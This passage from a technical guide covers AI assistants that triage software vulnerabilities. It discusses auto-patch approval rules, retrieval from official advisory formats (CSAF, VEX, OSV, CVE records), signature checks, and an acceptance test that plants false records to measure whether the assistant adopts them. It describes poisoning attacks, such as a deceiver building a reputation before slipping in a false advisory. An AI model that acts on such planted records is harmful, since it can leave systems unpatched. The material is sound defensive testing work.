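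When the developers have published a fix, using it is usually safer than asking a model to write another. In one of Le and colleagues' trials, an agent searched the web for the official fix and followed it. Looking up the fix defeats the purpose of a benchmark, but it is sensible in real maintenance.

### When to block an automatic patch

Some findings should stop an agent from installing a fix without a person's approval, while others only call for another check.

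| Finding | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The version isn't in the official registry | Stop |
| The package is new to the project | Stop until a person confirms where it comes from |
| The release notes don't mention the flaw | Continue if the code change matches the advisory |
| The source code isn't public | Continue only if the supplier's own advisory names the version |
| A test fails, or the exploit still works | Stop and report the result |
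| Nobody has a working exploit to test with | Continue with a supplier's release, but ask a person to review a machine-written patch |
| The workaround switches off a login, encryption or another protection | Stop |

A "not affected" answer shouldn't close a ticket unless the assistant backs it with a fact that someone can check.

These checks take time, especially if someone has to build a test system, and a real flaw stays unpatched in the meantime. The median gap before exploitation is 80 days, so a day of testing is usually acceptable, but it may be too long for a flaw like React2Shell, which attackers were using within a day.

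For an urgent flaw, the agent can confirm the version and the vendor's advisory in seconds, then install the release on a few servers that the team can easily restore. The remaining tests can run while those servers are in use. If the other servers have to wait for the patch, the team can restrict access to them from the internet.

Nims argued at the forum that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. This is a good reason to install a supplier's release quickly, but a weaker one for rushing a patch that a model wrote, because a bad patch can leave the flaw open while the team believes it is closed.

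Sharma and colleagues note that some automatic update tools wait several days before proposing any new release. The delay gives other people time to notice if a release is malicious, but a team can reasonably skip it for an urgent security fix that has passed the checks.

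## Building and testing retrieval on authoritative advisories

If a supplier publishes machine-readable advisories, an assistant can fetch the facts about a vulnerability directly instead of searching the web for pages that mention it. The model then only has to explain those facts. This gives bad pages fewer chances to influence the answer, but it can't correct a mistake in the advisory itself.

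### CSAF documents and VEX statements

The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is an advisory format from the standards organisation OASIS. A CSAF document is a structured text file that names its publisher, lists products and gives each product's status for each vulnerability. The approved version is OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.0* (2022), which became an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, in May 2025 (OASIS, 2025). The latest draft of the next version, OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), dates from February. Slides for a June discussion, Troopers' *Roundtable Supply Chain Security* (2026), describe version 2.1 as nearly ready, but OASIS doesn't seem to have approved it yet.

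A program could easily misread `recommended`, one of the nine product statuses the draft defines. A supplier may give any version this status, even an affected one, for example because the fixed versions turned out to have a worse flaw. A program looking for a fix should therefore read `fixed` or `first_fixed` instead.

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a flaw affects a particular product. In CSAF, the status can be fixed, affected, not affected or under investigation. If the status is "affected", the supplier must include advice on what to do, even if only that no fix is planned. If it is "not affected", the supplier must give a reason, either as a written explanation or as a standard code such as `inline_mitigations_already_exist`. A written explanation is more useful to a team checking the claim, because that code doesn't identify the protection.

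The draft also requires publishers who withdraw an advisory to remove its lists of products and vulnerabilities and explain the withdrawal. An assistant that reads the current file then can't pick up an old version number from those lists. By contrast, Red Hat's page on one of the false SQLite records still began by describing the flaw.

There seems to be no public count of suppliers that use CSAF. The Troopers slides mention only "many (big) companies". Microsoft publishes advisories in the format, according to OASIS's announcement. CISA's *Transforming Vulnerability Management* reports that the agency uses it for advisories on industrial control systems and medical devices. A team can get a more useful figure by counting how many of its own products come from suppliers with a CSAF feed. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, runs a directory of feeds and a collection of copied advisories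 that help with this.

### Finding a supplier's feed

A program that collects CSAF advisories starts from the supplier's main web domain. Under the draft's rules, it looks for a `provider-metadata.json` file at a fixed path on that domain and checks whether the site's `security.txt` links to one. If neither step finds anything, it tries a special subdomain. The metadata file lists the locations of the supplier's advisories and signing keys.

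The supplier offers the advisories either as a structured feed or in folders sorted by year, with a list of recent changes. If the supplier meets the standard's highest level, "trusted provider", each advisory comes with two more files. One contains a hash, a short value that is computed from the advisory and changes if anyone alters the text. The other contains a digital signature, which the supplier creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The program must check the hash and the signature before it processes the advisory.

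Suppliers below that level don't have to sign anything, so an unsigned advisory may well be genuine.

When moving to version 2.1, a supplier may run old and new feeds side by side for a while and then stop maintaining the old one. The metadata file can include an end date for the old feed, and programs should warn their users when fewer than 90 days remain. A program that ignores the date could keep reading the old feed after updates stop and find no new vulnerabilities in it.

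### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. If the key belongs to the supplier, the assistant can confirm who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true. MITRE published the false SQLite records, so a MITRE signature on them would have been valid.

The program also has to check that it has the right key. Since it finds the key through the supplier's website, an attacker who took over the site could replace both the advisories and the key. To guard against this, the program can save the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, and alert a person if the fingerprint changes. An attacker can also set up a lookalike site and publish false advisories with signatures that pass the check, so a person should confirm each supplier's domain before the program accepts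 advisories from it.

A signature also doesn't show that an advisory is up to date. The draft requires signatures to remain valid for at least 30 days, and ideally 90, so an outdated copy can pass the check for weeks after the supplier corrects the original. The program can detect an outdated copy by comparing its date with the supplier's list of recent changes.

Signatures from aggregators, which collect copies of many suppliers' advisories, prove even less. If a supplier hasn't signed an advisory, the aggregator adds its own signature. According to the draft, that signature confirms only that the file hasn't changed since the aggregator downloaded it.

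Signatures still help against fake notices that imitate a supplier, a tactic Park and colleagues expect deceivers to try. If a supplier normally signs its advisories, the assistant can reject an unsigned one that claims to come from that supplier.

### OSV records and the parts of a CVE record

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains the OSV format, which is designed for open-source packages. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* lists 24 software sources that the OSV database covers, including Debian, Ubuntu, npm and PyPI.

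An OSV record gives affected versions as a series of events. For the image library in the first section, a `fixed` event at 2.5 would mean version 2.5 is safe, but a `last_affected` event at 2.5 would mean it is vulnerable. The format separates two statements that people easily confuse when copying a description by hand.

Ubuntu's documentation includes an example OSV record, in version 1.7.0 of the format, for CVE-2025-6491, a flaw in PHP. The record's list of aliases is empty, and the CVE identifier appears in the `upstream` field, so a program that searched only the aliases would miss the record. The description gives the PHP project's fixed versions, such as 8.1.33. A model that read only the description might tell an Ubuntu user to install 8.1.33, even if Ubuntu had backported the fix to an older version.

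A CVE record stores the CNA's data and each ADP's data separately, so a program can tell which organisation supplied each field. From April to July 2026, the CVE Program ran a pilot in which suppliers added information about their own products to other organisations' records (schedule in CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026). Siemens gives the example of CVE-2025-2884, a flaw in a standard design for security chips that some of its products inherit. Readers of the CVE record can now learn that Siemens products are affected without finding Siemens's own advisory.

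Siemens plans to add unaffected products to CVE records later. For now, it lists them only in its advisories and CSAF files, so a Siemens product's absence from a CVE record doesn't show that it is safe. In May, the CVE Program still had no general policy or criteria for ADPs, so developers have to decide what each ADP may contribute to an answer.

### A retrieval design

A developer can combine these formats in the following design.

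1. Look up the exact identifier before any similarity search. If the question contains a CVE identifier, a program fetches that CVE record and every advisory that names it. This avoids the mix-ups between neighbouring CVE numbers that Zhou and colleagues found. If the user only describes the flaw, a similarity search can suggest possible identifiers, and the program then looks up each one. If several fit, the assistant asks the user which one they mean.

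2. Fix the permitted sources for each field. As the sudo example showed, a source can be right about one field and misleading about another. The program should enforce these limits itself, because a model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

3. Recheck the record's state when answering. The CVE database changes within hours, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The program therefore asks the live CVE list whether the record is published, disputed or rejected, and gives the model any explanation along with the result. If the list is unavailable, the answer should include the date of the saved copy.

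4. Label the origin of every claim. The label gives the organisation that made the claim, the date and any known original source. CSAF helps here because a severity score can include a link to whoever first assigned it. For the SQLite records, a label such as "outside report published by MITRE, not confirmed by SQLite" would have given readers a reason to check.

5. Keep exploit repositories and blogs in a lower class. The assistant may use them to explain how an attack might work, but never to decide which versions are affected, which version contains the fix or whether a system is safe.

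6. Abstain when no permitted source answers the question. The assistant should name the missing fact and who could supply it. It can still offer a severity estimate if it labels it as its own. At the CVE Program's July forum, Erick Galinkin said that models may give more useful estimates when they assess each CVSS input against defined criteria than when they produce a score directly.

The table shows one way to set the limits in steps 2 and 5.

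| Source | May decide | May not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the installed package | Affected and fixed versions, workarounds | The status of other suppliers' packages |
| CNA's part of the CVE record | The record's state, the description, versions of the original software | The status of a package with backported fixes |
| CISA's part of the CVE record | Whether there is evidence of attacks | Fixed versions |
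| A supplier's ADP part | Which of its own products are affected | Anything about other products |
| Exploit repositories and blogs | Nothing | Versions, fixes or "not affected" |

Even with good sources, the model can make mistakes when it writes the answer. A second program can compare every version number and package name in the draft with the permitted fields, and block any that don't appear there. This check would miss a sentence that misuses a permitted number, such as "2.5 is affected" when 2.5 contains the fix. It is therefore safer for the program to compare the installed version with the affected range and give the model the result to explain.

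While the false SQLite records were still published, the assistant would have found them in a permitted source and reported critical flaws despite these measures. The label might have prompted someone to check, and the live lookup would have shown the rejection once MITRE issued it. Catching the error sooner required someone to check SQLite's source code.

### The first hours after disclosure

Official sources are often slow or silent when a flaw first becomes public. Participants in the CVE Program's forum reported backlogs in publishing CVE records and in adding data to them. Exploit code can be most useful at this stage because it may show how an attack works and let a team test a workaround before the supplier releases a patch.

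Black Kite's *2026 Supply Chain Vulnerability Report* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before public disclosure. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the median of 80 days between publication and exploitation, since a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average far below the median. The choice of public sources can't help with an undisclosed flaw, but it matters in the days after disclosure, when people have begun writing about the flaw and the supplier hasn't yet published a full advisory.

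An assistant strictly restricted to official sources is simple to build and test, and an outsider can't influence its answers just by publishing a blog post. For a new flaw, though, the assistant may have only a short CVE description to report, and analysts may turn to an ordinary search engine without these protections.

An assistant that ranks its sources reads everything but gives official pages priority, which makes it more useful on the first day. But ranking protects an assistant least when official sources have published nothing on the question, since a false write-up can then be the highest-ranked document that answers it. Park and colleagues also warn that a deceiver could defeat a ranking based on past reliability by publishing good material for a while before adding a false document.

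Human review can handle cases that no fixed rule covers, but it takes time. If 5% of the roughly 316 new CVE records a day concern a team's software, and each takes 20 minutes to review, the team must review about 16 records a day, which takes more than five hours. If it reviews only the one in eight for which official sources lack an important fact, the work falls to about 40 minutes.

A team can use different approaches for different questions. Strictly restricting sources is best for questions about affected versions, fixes and "not affected" status, because a mistake there can leave a system exposed. Ranked sources are good enough for explaining how an attack might work, provided the answer labels them. A person should review any proposal to postpone a patch or drop a protection because of an unofficial claim.

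On the first day, such an assistant might answer: "The supplier hasn't published affected versions yet. Two unconfirmed exploits on GitHub target the login page. Restricting internet access to that page would be a sensible precaution until the supplier publishes more." If the exploits turn out to be fake, the team will have restricted only one page and can easily lift the restriction.

### An acceptance test

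Before relying on the assistant, a team can plant false records in a private copy of its document collection, as Park and colleagues did, and count how often the assistant accepts them. During the test, the assistant also has to look up CVEs in that copy instead of the live CVE list. Otherwise, it would find no live record of an invented flaw and pass too easily.

The planted records should cover the kinds of mistakes the team expects to meet:

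- a flaw that doesn't exist
- a real flaw with the wrong fixed version
- a correct description under a neighbouring CVE identifier
- a rejected record in an outdated copy
- several copies of the same false claim

Some of them belong among the blogs and exploit repositories, and others among the official records. The first group tests whether the limits on sources work. The second group imitates the SQLite case, which those limits can't prevent. It makes sense to report the two results separately, because a perfect score on the first could hide a poor one on the second.

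The team then asks ordinary questions about these flaws, such as "Which version fixes this?", and repeats each question without the planted record. If the assistant gives the same wrong answer both times, the error probably came from the model's training or another document, and the team doesn't count it as an adoption. Logging whether the planted record reached the model also helps. If it didn't, the result shows that the filter works, but not how the model would respond to a false record that got past it.

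If the assistant adopts none of the false records in 50 independent trials, its true adoption rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. At a 6% rate, the chance of seeing no adoptions would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. In general, the 95% upper limit after *n* trials without an adoption is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Independent trials | Adoptions | Highest true rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
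|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 50 | 0 | 6% |
| 50 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Repeating a question doesn't create an independent trial. If a team asks ten times about each of five false records, it has tested only five records, and the limit for new ones may be closer to 45% than to 6%. The team would learn much more from fifty different records. Even then, the limit applies only to false records like those in the test, and a deceiver who has studied the assistant may fool it more often.

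The team also has to measure how often the assistant wrongly refuses to use true records, because an assistant that refuses every question would never adopt a false one. The test set for this should include genuine records that look suspicious, such as one with "n/a" in the product field, one with a machine-written description, and one that a supplier recently corrected. It should also include some records from the first days after disclosure, when refusals are most likely.

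Suppose a team tests two assistants on 50 false and 100 true records, and expects one in 100 real questions to concern a false record. The last two rows apply the test results to 1,000 real questions.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False records adopted in the test | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| True records refused in the test | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| False records adopted per 1,000 questions | 0 | 0.4 |
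| True records refused per 1,000 questions | 396 | About 50 |

Assistant A looks safer, but the difference between none and two in 50 could easily be chance. The difference in refusals is much too large to be chance. If a person needs 20 minutes to handle each refusal, A takes up about 115 more hours of the team's time than B per 1,000 questions. A team might still choose A if one missed patch could be disastrous, or if it expects deceivers to target it, in which case one in 100 would be too low. Setting the acceptable rates before the test prevents anyone from adjusting them to fit a favourite product.

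The team should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the search system or the list of permitted sources. It can also mark a planted record as rejected and measure how long the assistant keeps presenting it as valid. If the assistant rechecks the record's state before each answer, its next answer should mention the rejection.
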